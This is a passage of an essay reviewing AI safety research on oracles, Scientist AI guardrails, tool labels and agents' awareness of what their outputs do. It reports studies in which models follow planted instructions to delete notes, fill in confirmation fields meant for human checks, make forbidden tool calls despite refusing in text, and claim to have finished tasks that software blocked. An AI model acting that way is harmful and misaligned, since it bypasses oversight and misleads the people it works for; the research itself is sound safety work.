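In the bank example, the software around this Predictor would look for a forecast that remains correct after publication, so it would choose 0.5, not 0.1. If several forecasts qualified, it would choose among them by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest chance of harm. A further check, the guardrail, compares the danger of releasing a forecast with the danger of withholding it. It measures danger in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. If withholding the forecast leaves the chance of a run at 0.1, publishing 0.5 raises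 the log-odds from about −2.2 to 0. A guardrail that allows an increase of at most 1 would therefore withhold the only accurate forecast. Withholding it might be the right decision, but the decision would follow from a limit that people set, not from a preference hidden inside the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. To bring about a large, difficult harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, typically across many queries. Few Predictors should make exactly the right combination of errors, and training gives no direct reward for making it. They prove that

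P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the training objective about equally well. *C* limits how much training can increase that share. The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot's guardrail, which can do serious damage only by missing 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

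The proof is simple once one accepts its assumptions, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. The chatbot figure is not much help, because a single mistaken belief about what harms people could produce all 10,000 errors. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and *R* would include Predictors with such a belief, but then the share could be far larger than the illustration suggests.

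### Whether anyone can keep a system ignorant

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but objected that nobody knows how to build one. Knowing that it affects the world can often help a system predict the world, so training for accurate predictions may produce the knowledge that the designers want to exclude. The commenter thought that two of Byrnes's three examples of self-unaware systems, a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and a system modelled on the human neocortex, could become self-aware. Byrnes conceded that the third, an idealised predictor on an impossibly powerful computer, was not obviously self-unaware either.

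Byrnes replied that designers could keep records of the system's own operations, such as "I wrote '0' into register X", out of its world-model. He sees this as a hardware and software design problem, like those in computer security. It would at least be easier than removing every trace of the system's influence from the data. Another commenter, who had worked for a company that sold advertising insights, recalled that the company scrubbed personal details from its customer data to the legal standard, but later found it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people. But a neural network learns its own internal representations, so keeping records of the system's operations separate in the surrounding program does not ensure that the network will keep them separate.

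Rubi and Johannes also think an oracle that is blind to its own impact would be ideal for safety. They think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. One difficulty is that historical data contains no cases in which the oracle's forecast changed the outcome. An oracle that will account for its influence can therefore fit the data as well as one that will ignore it, and the difference may appear only once people use the forecasts.

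A capable predictor might also work out that it has influence. Rubi and Johannes suggest that it could infer its own existence from a simple fact, such as that machines can make predictions. Language models have inferred facts that experimenters left out of their training data. Byrnes replies that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective. The story of Brad Pitt with amnesia partly supports him. But Pitt may eventually realise who he is, and a designer would need some reason to think that the oracle will never make a similar discovery.

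An oracle can even produce self-fulfilling forecasts without making that connection. If it predicts a world that contains an oracle like itself, it has to predict that oracle's forecast, which depends on a further forecast, and so on until the series settles on a fixed point. Several counterfactual oracles can also approach a fixed point together. If a second bank-run oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but knows that the newspaper will print the first oracle's 0.1, it gives 0.18. A third oracle that expects people to act on the 0.18 gives 0.244, and the tenth gives about 0.45, which is close to the fixed point of 0.5. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question.

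The 2026 Scientist AI avoids the objections about hiding knowledge, because it does not matter if the Predictor learns that it has influence. Its designers have to show that training leaves the Predictor with no reason to use that influence, which may be just as hard to verify. They acknowledge that a hidden goal-seeking process could in principle form inside the network, but rely on the argument that it would rarely produce the necessary pattern of errors.

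Harm can also occur without anyone planning it. Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that evolution has no self-awareness but behaves in some ways as if it were trying to preserve itself and acquire resources. A deletion command removes the same folder whether the system that wrote it was scheming, was mistaken or had no concept of itself.

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter made a related objection to the claim that a classifier is not an agent. An AI trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess-playing agent once someone labelled its outputs "moves". A reasonable reply is that powerful agents are hard to contain because they choose outputs for their effects, and will choose different ones if people respond differently. A good oracle's answer does not depend on people's responses in this way. If bank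 customers became calmer, so that the chance of a run was 0.1 + 0.2*x*, the counterfactual oracle would still give 0.1. The oracle that exploits its influence would change its behaviour, since announcing that a run was certain would no longer improve its score. But this reply concerns only why the system produces an output, and a chess classifier connected to a robot arm will move the pieces whatever anyone calls its outputs.

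### With tools and no person in between

Byrnes lists the need for a human in the loop as a disadvantage of his oracle. He also warns that a self-unaware *agent* would immediately begin to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model, with results that are hard to predict. A harness makes this more likely because it returns the result of each command to the system. A system that writes `rm -r old_logs` and then sees that the folder is missing has evidence of its own influence. If it uses that evidence, it is no longer self-unaware in the way Byrnes intended, but if it cannot, it will not connect the missing folder with its command and may be just as likely to write another deletion.

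The oracle that is certain its outputs affect nothing would be even worse if it had tools. Its estimate of P(executed) is fixed at zero by design, so no evidence can raise it. It would never check its target, and it would attribute every accident it caused to something else.

A counterfactual oracle hardly fits into a harness. Its operators switch it off before anyone uses its answer, so it never receives a result or takes a second step. Developers also can't reward it for a command that works, because the command runs only when the reward is zero. They could instead reward it for predicting which command a human engineer will run when an erasure hides the prediction. In ordinary use, the harness would then execute the predicted command. The oracle would have no incentive to manipulate anyone, but the harness would also execute its mistakes, including any it learned from the engineers.

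Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, might work better with tools because it does not depend on the system's ignorance. The oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe, and a harness could restrict commands in the same way. They warn, however, that answers that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. The same is true of commands. Copying a customer list into a shared folder may be harmless, and so may making that folder public, but doing both exposes the list.

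Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have software carry out the answers. Adding new observations to the queries could then restore the situational awareness that the design was meant to exclude.

In the 2026 version, any agent sits outside the Predictor. An untrusted agent can propose actions, and the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the harm from each one before the surrounding software executes it. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety system, gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. To judge the patch, the Predictor needs information about which server the patch will reach and whether anyone can undo it. So this arrangement still requires channel knowledge,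 but places it in the Predictor, which is supposed to use it only to answer questions. The agent may or may not have it too.

The safety proof covers only the Predictor, not the agent or the combined system, and the guardrail's rule needs more work before it could supervise an agent on long tasks. The rule treats withholding an output as the safe choice, which could be a serious mistake if the output is a patch for a security hole that attackers are already using. Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of a serious accident by 0.1 or more, and an agent takes 100 actions that each raise them by 0.05. Every action passes, but if the increases add together, an initial 0.1% chance of an accident rises to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that designers could set a risk budget for the whole task and divide it among the actions, but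 they leave the details to future work.

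## The case for telling an agent what its outputs do and nothing about its training

Developers could tell an agent where its commands run, what those commands can destroy and whether anyone can undo the damage, without telling it how they train it or who watches it. The agent would then have the facts it needs to foresee an accident, but not those it would need to please a grader now and pursue some other aim later.

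An agent is about to write `rm -r old_logs`. A developer who holds this middle position might put three facts in its context: commands run on the company's live file server, deleted files do not go to the trash, and the last backup is eleven hours old. She would leave out that a safety team reads one run in fifty, and that the model's last round of training rewarded it for finishing tasks.

### Why the two kinds of fact can come apart

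Two statements are logically independent if the truth or falsity of one never settles the other. "This command deletes live customer records" and "somebody reads the logs of this run" pass that test, because all four combinations can occur:

| | Somebody reads the logs | Nobody reads the logs |
|---|---|---|
| **The command deletes live records** | A bank's security team reviews what its agents do | A small shop installed an agent and forgot about it |
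| **The command deletes copies** | A developer runs a safety test | An engineer tries out a script on her laptop |

The same goes for gradient updates, the small adjustments to a model's internal numbers that make up training. A developer can train a model on records of real work or on simulated tasks, and can also run the model on real or simulated tasks without training on them.

The expected-damage formula includes neither the log-reader nor the gradient update. A developer can therefore give an agent every input to the formula without stating any of the facts about training that Carlsmith's first requirement for scheming involves.

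The division is harder to draw when human oversight affects what an output does. If a manager has to approve a payment before the bank receives it, an agent that doesn't know about her will misjudge how likely the payment is to go through. A technician who can restore deleted files within the hour reduces the loss from a deletion. A developer could tell the agent only about people who can stop or reverse its actions. The agent would then learn that payments over $1,000 wait for approval, but not what the manager looks for or that an auditor reads the logs a week later.

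An agent may draw conclusions about testing from what it learns about its target, because logically independent facts can still be evidence for each other. How much it could infer this way is a separate question. The middle position also doesn't protect against an agent that already wants to do damage.

This position combines ideas that different people defend separately, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the rest. Carlsmith's interest in limiting the information coding models have about their situation supports withholding facts about training. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor needs information about consequences, although its current design does not depend on keeping it ignorant. Engineers who put warning labels on tools want software to be able to identify the destructive ones, but their reasons concern confirmation prompts and data theft, not scheming.

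### System prompts and environment labels

The simplest way to give an agent these facts is to write them in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts at the start of the context. A short paragraph can name the server, the account and the backups. But the developer may get a fact wrong, and the paragraph does not update when the set-up changes. A developer may write "practice copy" in March and connect the agent to the live server in June. In the 2026 security tests, one prompt included the false statement that there was no internet access.

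Engineers often attach an environment label to the target itself, putting "prod" or "staging" in a server's name or in a setting that programs can read, so an agent can find the label by checking where it is. The label stays with the machine even when the prompt goes out of date. But the label is wrong if somebody builds a live server from a staging server's settings and forgets to change the name. A correct label can also mislead, since a staging server may still hold the real address book.

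Such a label has to be fairly accurate before an agent can rely on it. In the clean-up example, running the command made sense only if the chance of a live target was below 1 in 401, and the agent started with an estimate of 5%. Suppose every practice copy has the right label, but a fraction *e* of live servers are wrongly marked "staging". An agent that reads "staging" should then put the chance of a live target at

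0.05*e* / (0.95 + 0.05*e*)

This is below the threshold only if *e* is less than 4.75%, or about one live server in 21. If one live server in ten has the wrong label, the chance is still 0.52%, so the agent should look for more evidence before it runs the command.

### Labels on tools

Developers can also label the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A server offers the tools, and the application runs the model and forwards its calls to the server. In a post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four optional yes-or-no hints that a server's author can attach to each tool:

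| Hint | What it describes | If missing | What an application might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation dialog if yes |
| Destructive | Its changes can destroy, not just add | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| Open-world | It deals with things outside a closed domain | Yes | Check its output for untrusted content if yes |

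By default, a tool with no hints counts as one that can destroy things, act on outside systems and do further harm if the agent calls it twice. The idempotent hint, which indicates whether repeating a call has any further effect, would help an agent that paid an invoice, lost its connection and is about to pay again.

None of the hints covers whether the target is live. A tool that deletes database tables has the same destructive hint whether it is connected to a practice copy or to the customers' records. A working group on the protocol is considering whether software should evaluate some hints when a tool is called, which could help. The danger also depends on the agent's other tools. Searching a mailbox is harmless by itself, but an agent that can also read strangers' web pages and send messages may follow an instruction on one of those pages and send the mail to an attacker.

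A server's author can also lie by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol therefore requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original discussion how an application could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise left the weight given to the hints up to each application. A false read-only hint is worse than no hint, because an application that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous.

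Many tools have no labels. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one. Of the 195 that started, 194 offered tools. Every tool was labelled on 72 of these servers and none on the other 122, which left 58.8% of the 2,766 tools without labels. An agent connected to an unlabelled server has no labels to help it tell a weather lookup from a deletion.

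The hints go to the application, which need not pass them to the model and often ignores them itself. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source applications and development kits. In 39 of them, the destructive hint made no difference, because the application either asked the user about such calls even without the hint or did not ask despite it. By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step. On the server side, an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own. The developers of one mapping server had turned off its confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

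Labels could prevent more unapproved destructive actions if applications used them. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications and found that, under default settings, 60.7% of the combinations would run the tool without any enforced human approval. If every application asked before using any tool that lacked a "read-only" or "not destructive" label, the figure would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases would be destructive tools wrongly labeled as safe. Applications would also interrupt users more often, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them. Among harmless tools that had looked destructive enough to enter the sample, the share of combinations in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

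### Previews

A dry run shows what a particular call would do to a particular target, without doing it. The `rm` command has no such mode, but listing the contents of old_logs first serves the same purpose and would reveal last month's invoices. Other tools have a built-in preview of the records they would change. A preview is more informative than a general warning about deletion, but it covers only the effects its author thought to include. It might list 300 customer accounts and omit the 300 cancellation emails that go out when the accounts close. The target can also change between the preview and the real run.

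Sometimes the model can skip the preview. Yao and colleagues estimate that 8.9% of destructive tools have a safeguard that the model can satisfy by itself, such as a dry-run setting it can switch off or a field in which it enters "confirm=true". They tested one such tool, which deleted notes. When the user asked it to delete a note, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash filled in the confirmation on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server requested it. These deletions were legitimate, but the model treated a step meant to make somebody stop and check as an ordinary field to fill in.

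They also planted an instruction among the notes to delete a second note that the user wanted to keep. DeepSeek's model never tried to delete it. The other four tried, and when the planted text did not mention the confirmation field, they still filled it in and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

An agent can have access to accurate predictions of what its actions will do and still fail to use them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as pushing boxes through a maze and moving objects with a robot arm. The system prompt told the agents that they could first try any action in an exact copy of the environment. Most of the nine models did worse on average when they had this option, and only the GPT-5 family improved. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models asked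 for a simulation less than 1% of the time, and larger GPT models used simulations less than smaller ones. Newer models may be better at this.

### Agents that predict the effects themselves

Developers cannot write down every consequence in advance, so some researchers have tried to get agents to work out the effects themselves. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Web Agents with World Models*, prompted by web agents that repeatedly made the same irreversible mistake, such as buying a non-refundable flight ticket. They suspected that the models did not know what their clicks would do, so they showed four leading models a web page, an action and two possible next pages, and asked which page would follow. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. But when GPT-4o had to pick the best of ten actions, telling it what each would lead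 to raised its accuracy from 53% to 73%.

Chae and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model on about 14,000 recorded steps to describe what would change on the page after an action. The agent proposed several actions, the smaller model predicted the result of each, and a third model scored the predicted results. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, rose from 12.8% to 16.6%. In a sample of 50 wrong predictions, 42% described things that would not be on the page, such as products the shop did not sell.

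The scoring model had learned to estimate progress towards the user's goal. It would give buying a second ticket a low score because the purchase brought the trip no closer, without accounting for the money spent, so a harmful action that advanced the task could get a high score. The design also made the agent choose one of its candidate actions even if all of them were bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) addresses that problem by sending the predicted results back to the agent, which can revise its proposals before it acts.

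Predicting what an output will do is harder when the tools are poorly documented. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) removed or obscured tool descriptions and tested whether agents could learn what the tools did by using them. In its method, ToolObserver, an agent attempts a task, a second model uses the record to rewrite the tool descriptions, and the process repeats. In one setting, where the descriptions gave no information about the tools' inputs, GPT-5 first scored zero because it kept calling the tools without any input. It scored 0.86 after ToolObserver rewrote the descriptions, and 0.95 with perfect documentation.

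The method worked less well with tools whose behaviour is hard to describe. In chess, GPT-5 had to choose among four unlabelled advisers, each strongest in a different phase of the game. It picked the best adviser 23.5% of the time at first and 40.1% after practice, compared with 64.4% when it was given full descriptions.

Trial and error is a reasonable way for an agent to learn about a chess adviser, but trying an unlabelled deletion tool even once may delete a company's records. The agent could practise on a copy if someone has told it which system is the copy. Hallinan and colleagues' approach can therefore fill in missing tool descriptions, but it still depends on the kind of information that environment labels supply.

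### Trying to prove an action wrong

BLACKSWAN, a method introduced in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by investigating without changing anything. The name refers to Karl Popper's point that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. The method is meant to catch wrong actions that pass every check for whether they are right. For example, an agent asked to split a dinner bill may confirm the total and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

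BLACKSWAN holds back any action that would change something and takes the agent through three steps. With `rm -r old_logs`, they might go like this:

1. **Expect.** The agent states what the action should achieve: it will remove old log files and free disk space.
2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which that could be wrong. The folder might contain something other than logs, or another program might still be reading from it.
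3. **Test.** It checks each suspicion against what it has already seen or by taking new actions that only read. Here it lists the folder and finds the invoices.

One confirmed suspicion is enough to stop the action. The agent then drafts a replacement, such as a command that deletes only files ending in ".log". If the replacement would also change something, it goes through the same steps. The agent has to write down all its suspicions before testing any of them, so that it cannot drop the awkward ones or raise only those it expects to dismiss.

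Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications with 457 functions for an agent to call. On the 417 hardest tasks, the model Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 58.4% of the time when it executed every action immediately and 84.7% with BLACKSWAN. The best competing method reached 69.8%. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, BLACKSWAN still reached 81.5%, while the best competing method reached 56.3%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

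A further comparison, again without extended reasoning, shows where the improvement came from:

| What the agent asks | Writes its points down before testing | Forms them while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped very little unless the agent committed to its suspicions in advance. This fits the finding that agents with a perfect simulator often failed to benefit from it. Those agents had a way to check, but no procedure made them say what they were checking for.

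Success on AppWorld mostly reflects whether the agent finished the job, so these figures are only indirect evidence about damage. Collateral changes, meaning changes the task did not call for, are a more relevant measure. BLACKSWAN made 26% fewer of them than ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence in favour of an action. On three of the four models tested, BLACKSWAN completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

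Two features of BLACKSWAN would matter more on a live system than in a simulation. First, it has to know which tool calls only read data. If a tool's author has wrongly labelled a deletion as read-only, the agent could delete something while investigating. Second, it lets an action proceed when carrying it out is the only way to settle a suspicion. That is sensible for an edit that someone can reverse. But if the agent can't tell whether deleting a folder will crash another program without deleting it, BLACKSWAN will let the deletion proceed.

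An agent in that position could ask someone instead. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a separate controller, SURE-Act, to choose between asking the user, searching for information, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. To create training data, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, made the agent take each available kind of step, and let it finish the task on its own. The controller learned to predict whether the task would succeed, what the interaction would cost, and whether the agent would at some point take an irreversible action without the required permission.

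The gains were modest, at most 0.0575 on an overall score that runs from 0 to 1. In the training data, 4.3% of runs in which the agent began by asking the user included an unauthorised irreversible action, compared with 4.8% when it began by searching and 3.7% when it began with an irreversible action. The comparison is rough, because irreversible actions were available at only about a fifth of the decision points. Still, there is no sign that one cautious step made the agent more careful for the rest of the task, which is a reason to check every consequential action, as BLACKSWAN does.

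The more an agent checks, the harder it is to keep it uninformed about its training and oversight. If an agent reads a server's settings file to find out whether the server is live, it may also learn from that file where its own logs are sent and who receives them.

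## Whether current models track which of their outputs take effect

Telling an agent which server its commands reach helps only if the agent uses that fact when it writes a command. Researchers have rarely measured directly whether agents do this. In the closest tests, they ask a model what it can affect, or compare what it writes to the user with the tool calls it makes.

### Questions about what a model can affect

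In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a large set of questions for testing models. Its "influence" questions concern what the model can causally affect. One asks whether the model can use the current conversation to change how it will respond in the future.

*AwarenessBench* reuses only the influence questions that test whether a model understands what is impossible for it, and mixes them with others, such as whether it needs three meals a day to live. The prompt explains that "you" means the model itself. The 18 models tested averaged about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. That average covers both kinds of question, so it doesn't show how well the models understood their influence.

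*AwarenessBench* treats the inability to act directly on the world as one of the fixed limits of a language model, which is reasonable for a chatbot but wrong for an agent. It therefore doesn't test whether a model knows which of its outputs take effect. For example, the right answer to "Can you delete a file on someone's computer?" depends on the harness, so a fair test would ask the question with and without a working deletion tool and give credit only if the model's answer changed.

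*AwarenessBench* also tests whether models can tell if a piece of text comes from training, testing or ordinary use. On a sample of 20 such questions, the median model scored higher than the average engineer, doctoral student or high-school student. This was the only skill at which the median model beat all three groups. Models therefore seem fairly good at recognising the kind of fact that would be withheld under the middle position, but the benchmark does not measure how well they recognise the kind that would be supplied.

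Models' answers to questions also don't reliably predict their behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a short description of a situation may not put a model in the same internal state as the real situation, with its tools and long inputs. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise regard models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models sometimes answered that a question needed no tool and then called one anyway.

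*DelegationBench* (2026) more directly compared judging with acting. Models first read 48 scenarios, each with a proposed action, and judged whether an agent should go ahead or ask the user. They were then given the same scenarios as tasks, with tools. Every model chose to ask less often in the tasks than in its judgements. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A model that took into account whether its outputs take effect might be expected to ask more often when acting, because a wrong judgement harms nobody.

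Much of that drop may come from the format. The models were given "ask" as a possible answer when judging, but had to come up with the action themselves when acting. Nothing in the acting task mentioned permission, although the harness did give them a way to ask. Each model also took the action more often in the scenarios where it more often approved it, so its judgements had some connection with what it did.

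### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

The contradiction is harder to explain away when a single run contains both a refusal and the refused action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for such runs in six models. They gave the models simulated tools in six fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked them to do things they should not do, often using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). According to their descriptions, the tools gave access to sensitive data. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to look up clinical data and export a document.

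They ran every scenario with a neutral system prompt, a cautious one and one that urged the model to use its tools. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Urging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
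| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Claude leads mostly because it uses tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

Even with the cautious prompt, 219 runs contained both a refusal and a forbidden call, and all six models produced some of them. Refusals were least reliable with the prompt that urged tool use. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude did so in 7.2% of the runs in which it refused.

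These numbers do not show that the models thought their calls would have no effect. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for refusals in the model's last message, after all its tool calls had finished. A model could therefore look up the records, see what they were and decline to pass them on. It might have known that the query ran but thought that only revealing the data was harmful. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting real-looking social security numbers into the tool call. It may have taken only the message seriously, or it may have expected the tool to need the numbers.

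Claude's reasoning in one run is more informative. Claude recognised a request as attempted manipulation, but decided to use the tools and let their access controls determine what the user could see. It then tried to read four secret passwords and keys. This makes sense only if it expected something to process the call. It mistakenly relied on a safeguard it had not checked. Software blocked the call in that run, but in the runs without such software, the imitation tool would have returned the secrets.

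Software blocked forbidden calls in a third of the runs, and Cartagena and Teixeira found no sign that this deterred the models. But their score could hardly have shown deterrence, because a model learned about the blocking only when the software rejected a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. Testing whether models adjust once they learn which calls get through would require measuring what they do after the first rejection.

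### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs on 2,304 prompts, written in groups of three: a request in an ordinary chat, the same request with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure on the model. The harmful requests included trades without approval and searches for private student records. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls, such as one in which the model filled in the approval field with "skip_approval".

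Their main measure, which they call conditioned divergence, considers only requests that the model refused in chat:

divergence = (refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools) / (refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary wording | Divergence under pressure |
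|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Refusing more in chat did not make a model safer with tools. Command-R-7B had the lowest divergence, partly because it seldom used tools, but every tool call it made in response to a harmful request with ordinary wording was unsafe.

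The prompts with tools were also worded differently, since they told the model to use particular tools. Rewording alone might have changed whether some models refused a chat request, so some of the divergence may be due to the wording rather than the tools. Gupta and colleagues also never executed the calls, so a model that predicted no effect from its call would have been right, although nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to predict this.

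They then looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity on harmful chat requests and on harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction, and they used how far a prompt moves the model's activity along it as a "refusal signal". In four of the five models, the signal on harmful requests was weaker when tools were present. Llama's signal was not weaker, but it still made unsafe calls. In every model, a weak signal helped to predict an unsafe call. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

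Restoring the weak signal only partly fixed the unsafe calls. Resetting it to its level in the matching chat prevented 13% to 34% of them in four models, mostly because the model made no call at all. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost entirely by stopping calls. Among the calls that the models still made, at least 80% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Its weakness also doesn't show why the models behaved differently. The signal could be weak because training had rarely connected refusal with tools, or because the model treated a tool call as less consequential.

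Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied a milder action, fetching a web page. They gave seven small open-weight models a harmful request and the address of a page that would help with it. The models fetched the page for between 7.8% and 89.9% of these requests, and 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal. When the request only asked for a summary of the same page, the models fetched it at least 95% of the time. So the harmfulness of a request influences whether a model calls a tool, though it often fails to prevent the call.

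Researchers replaced parts of requests with neutral wording to find out which parts mattered. Changing the task (such as explaining how to make something) altered the rate of calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for changing the topic. The models were responding to the purpose of the request, although fetching a page does little damage by itself.

Text answers are not always safer than tool calls. Mistral-7B fetched the fewest pages of the seven models, so it would have seemed the safest to someone who watched only tool calls, but it gave a harmful answer in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call.

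### Facts that a model has but does not act on

A model may also have the relevant fact and fail to use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step, it saw the whole maze, reasoned, and chose one of four directions.

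They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read facts from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, in positions outside their training data. The probes identified its exact location only 35% of the time, but were within one square 95.5% of the time.

Okcu and colleagues then compared the chosen move with the best move available, given what the model appeared to believe:

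belief-action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

In the clean-up example, an agent that believes there is a 5% chance of a live target and runs the command anyway has a gap of $9,525, the amount it gives up by not stopping. An agent that is wrongly certain the target is a copy has a gap of zero, because running the command is the best choice given its belief. Better information would help only the second agent, because the first already has what it needs to choose correctly.

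In the maze, reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, on a scale that has meaning only within the experiment. These figures are rough because Okcu and colleagues had to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each position, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing.

In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it. In other runs, researchers interrupted the model's reasoning to see which move it preferred. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of its answers about the current state of the maze remained correct.

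When a sentence added to the model's reasoning asserted that the model's second choice was the right move, the model usually switched to it, including in 62.5% of the cases where it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a chosen move worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. This suggests an agent may be more likely to act on something written in its reasoning than on something a probe can find inside it. But the added sentence named the move to make, while a reminder that a server is live leaves the model to work out what to do.

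### Claims to have acted

Models also report actions that never happened, which *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls "execution hallucinations". In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, claimed to have run code that it had no way to run.

When a model claims to have run code but has no tool for running it, the claim is a more direct sign that the model doesn't know which of its outputs take effect than a tool call that accompanies a refusal. In Gurram's experiments, the harness silently discarded some of the actions that models wrote, whereas here the model's context lists no tool that could run code. Even so, the model may only be imitating people who post a program's output and write that they ran it.

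*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* suggests that some agents do not check whether their plan is possible under the conditions they face. They may then omit or invent information that a tool needs and treat the call as valid. In preliminary observations, however, Cartagena and Teixeira saw models report that they had finished tasks even though their context showed that software had blocked the necessary calls. The models either ignored this information or misreported it.

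### Safety training or ignorance

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that the gap between refusals and tool calls comes from safety training. The people who rate a model's answers during training mostly read text, so the model learns to refuse in text. If the model chooses tools through partly separate internal processing, that training may not fully affect those choices. The rival explanation is that the model does not take into account that its calls execute. Both explanations predict a model that refuses in chat and makes harmful calls when it has tools.

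The evidence so far fits the training explanation better. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, which taught them nothing about what happens to a tool call. In the three cases where the trained models still used tools normally for harmless requests, they also made fewer harmful calls. Some harmful calls remained, and each result comes from a single training run. The cautious prompt in *Mind the GAP* likewise raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31% to 73% without telling it that its calls would run. But no one in these studies changed only what the models knew about execution, so ignorance could still explain part of the gap.

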